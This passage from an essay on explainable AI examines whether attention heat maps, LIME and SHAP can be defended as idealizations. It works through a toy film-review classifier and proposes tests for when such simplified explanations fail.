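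Sullivan finds "idealization failure" in the leading feature-importance methods, LIME and SHAP. (SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a model's output among its input features.) They fail the first rule because even the best method in one comparison agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination. But other researchers had built models whose most important feature LIME and SHAP failed to reveal, and found that small input changes could greatly change an explanation. She infers that these methods probably distort some difference-makers too.

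Her case on elimination is weaker than her case on the first rule. An attack shows that a method can fail on a model built to fool it, but not how often it fails on ordinary models. There was also more relevant evidence than she acknowledges. The sufficiency score in the 2019 ERASER benchmark, which tests the model on only the words that an explanation selects, is close to an elimination test. Elimination is more demanding, because the decision must stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly irrelevant words is removed.

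The first test doesn't apply to a heat map, because weights alone don't predict a verdict. The second applies once someone decides which shades count as irrelevant. Suppose the map for "plot was dreadful" shades "plot" darkest and "was" palest. If only "was" counts as irrelevant, the map passes, because the review stays negative without it. But if every word except "plot" counts as irrelevant, the map fails, because removing "dreadful" makes the verdict positive. The result depends on a cutoff that the map's designers seldom state.

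Sullivan also considers whether several imperfect explanations might succeed together. Chemists use two incompatible models of how atoms bond, because each captures something that the other misses. Developers could likewise combine LIME, SHAP and other methods, and an attack designed to defeat one of them might not work against the rest. But developers would need a rule for what to conclude when the methods disagree, and users may find several explanations more confusing than one.

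### What an attention heat map leaves out

The imaginary classifier differs from a real one in four ways. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes a test from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober that can be applied to each difference. By this test, an idealization is harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted effect much.

| What the heat map treats as absent | Does it make a difference for "plot was dreadful"? |
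|---|---|
| Differences in vector size | Yes, it decides the verdict |
| Mixing between words | It depends on the encoder |
| Interaction among words | Yes for the probability, no for which word made the verdict negative |
| Later layers | No, because this model has none |

Suppose "plot" and "dreadful" had word scores of 1 and −1 instead of 0.1 and −2.0. With the same attention weights, the total would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the classifier would call the review positive. It actually calls the review negative only because the score for "dreadful" is much larger in magnitude than the score for "plot", a difference the heat map does not show. In a transformer, the corresponding differences are in the lengths and directions of the value vectors, and they can be just as large.

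Mixing makes no difference with an averaging encoder, which computes each vector from one word alone. With a recurrent encoder, how much it matters varies by review.

A separate problem is that words can interact in their effect on the output even if each vector contains only its own word. Erasing "plot" and rescaling the other weights lowers the total by 0.96, and erasing "dreadful" raises it by 0.63. If these effects simply added up, erasing both words would lower the total by 0.33, but it raises the total by 0.54, to zero. This interaction matters to anyone predicting how the probability will respond to edits. It can be ignored if the only question is which word made the verdict negative, since "dreadful" is the only word whose removal changes the class. For "used to be my favorite", even that question depends on the interaction.

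Unlike the film-review classifier, a large language model may have dozens of later layers. Results from Cohen-Wang and colleagues give some idea of how misleading it can be to ignore them, since attention predicted the effects of removing text much more reliably once the researchers had learned how much each head mattered.

Testing the four assumptions separately has a weakness. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* criticizes the "decompositional strategy," which assumes that one can divide a system into relevant and irrelevant contributions and a model into accurate and inaccurate parts. It argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided this way and that their distortions should be judged as a whole.

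Suppose, in a variation on the running example, that a recurrent encoder has spread the content of "dreadful" over the whole review, so that the word scores are −0.8, −0.3 and −0.1. With the same weights, the total is still −0.54. Correcting the heat map for vector size alone would attribute −0.48 of this, or 89%, to "plot", which had only 60% of the shading before. The corrected map is more accurate about positions but more misleading about words, because the effect at "plot" came from its neighbor "dreadful". Correcting for vector size helps only if the map is also corrected for the mixing.

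This is a reason to test corrections in combination, which is possible in a network because the experimenter can run the original network with any combination of the assumptions applied. In physics or biology, there may be no way to restore everything that a model distorts.

### Where the simplification is licensed

The ideal gas law is useful partly because people know when to trust it. At low pressure the interactions it neglects are unimportant, and a gauge can measure the pressure. A defender of heat maps needs a similar measurable condition, and the best candidate in the attention experiments is the amount of mixing in the encoder.

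In experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, attention weights were better guides to a word's influence in models that mixed little or no information between words. Ignoring mixing therefore seems justified in those models but not in a typical recurrent one. A transformer mixes words in every layer, so ignoring mixing there is like using the ideal gas law at high pressure, where it is inaccurate.

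Even with the averaging encoder, attention and gradients ranked roughly one in six pairs of words in film reviews in opposite orders, and both of Jain and Wallace's measures ignored the direction of a word's effect. Their results can support reading a heat map as a rough guide to which words affected the output, but not to which words made a review negative, because the word scores still differ when the encoder doesn't mix the words.

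The averages also don't show how much mixing affects an individual review. A developer could do a simple check by running each word through the encoder alone and comparing its word score with the one it gets in the full review. If "plot" scores 0.1 both alone and in context, mixing made no difference to that vector. If it scores −0.8 in context, a heat map that shades "plot" is displaying an effect of other words. A recurrent encoder may process a single word oddly because single-word inputs are rare in training, so a large difference would be a warning sign rather than a measurement of the effect of mixing.

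A simplification that works for one question may not work for the next. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, makes this point against the economist Milton Friedman, who took the success of models with perfectly rational agents in some areas as evidence for using them in others. Falsely assuming that gas molecules don't collide works for Boyle's law, but it fails badly for predicting how fast a gas will spread from an open container, because collisions slow the gas down a great deal.

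A reader replied to Weatherson that an idealization's success does carry over to a new case if one knows *why* it worked and the same reason applies there. Weatherson agreed that the inference is better when the cases are closely related. For attention, this means good results with an averaging encoder on film reviews are some evidence about other models that don't mix words, but none about a transformer that reads hospital notes, even if its heat maps look the same.

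### Evidence that an idealization has failed

If developers could call any false explanation an idealization, the defense would excuse everything. Sullivan warns against success "by fiat", where someone rescues a method by announcing that it follows a new idealization practice. A defender of a heat map should have to state in advance which question the map answers, which falsehoods it relies on and for which models they are supposed to be harmless. Several kinds of result would then count against it:

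- Putting back a neglected factor, such as the word scores, changes the answer to the stated question.
- Removing words that the map treats as irrelevant changes the verdict.
- The map does no better than random shading, or a map of an untrained model, at predicting what happens when someone edits the text.
- People who see the map come to believe false things about the model that they would not have believed without it.

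If a defender claims only that a heat map is right for most reviews, one failure would not refute the claim, but frequent failures within the range the defender specified would. The defender could still make a weaker claim, for instance that the map only shows where the layer read from. That is usually true, but the defender would no longer be claiming that the map explains the verdict, which is what the idealization was supposed to defend.

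The heat map of "plot was dreadful" fails the first two tests when it is meant to identify the word that made the review negative and its reader relies on the darkest shade. For a classifier with one attention layer and no mixing, showing each word's contribution (weight times word score) would fix this. That display would be just as simple, so people's need for simplicity doesn't justify the original map.

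*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations fitted after training, even if they are only approximately true, provided that users know where the explanations depart from the truth and test their predictions. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". The requirement is sensible, but Oh admits that nobody has yet turned it into measurable criteria, such as how tight the bounds must be. Until someone does, developers can't use it to judge whether a given heat map is good enough.

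Formal proofs have strengthened the critics' case. Oh cites a 2024 paper in which Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Other researchers have proved that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both easy to interpret and guaranteed to be faithful is computationally intractable. These results concern what methods can guarantee in general, so some methods may still work on particular tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues found that methods designed for a specific question could do much better.

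Oh also replies to Rudin that a model simple enough to understand directly is itself a simplification of the world, so her alternative isn't free of falsehood either. The comparison overlooks that the two simplify different things. A simple loan model may be wrong about who will repay, but its formula still correctly explains why it refused someone. An inaccurate explanation of a complex model may be wrong about why that model refused them.

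The reply works better when the aim is to learn about the world rather than the model. Oh's main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue and used attention, among other methods, to see what the models relied on. The results suggested that in patients with diabetes the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones, lie unusually close to fat cells. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the difference statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass. Those measurements support the finding even if the attention maps misrepresented how the models worked. A doctor who wanted to know why a model had classified one patient's tissue as diabetic could not rely on the measurements in the same way, because they describe only the tissue.
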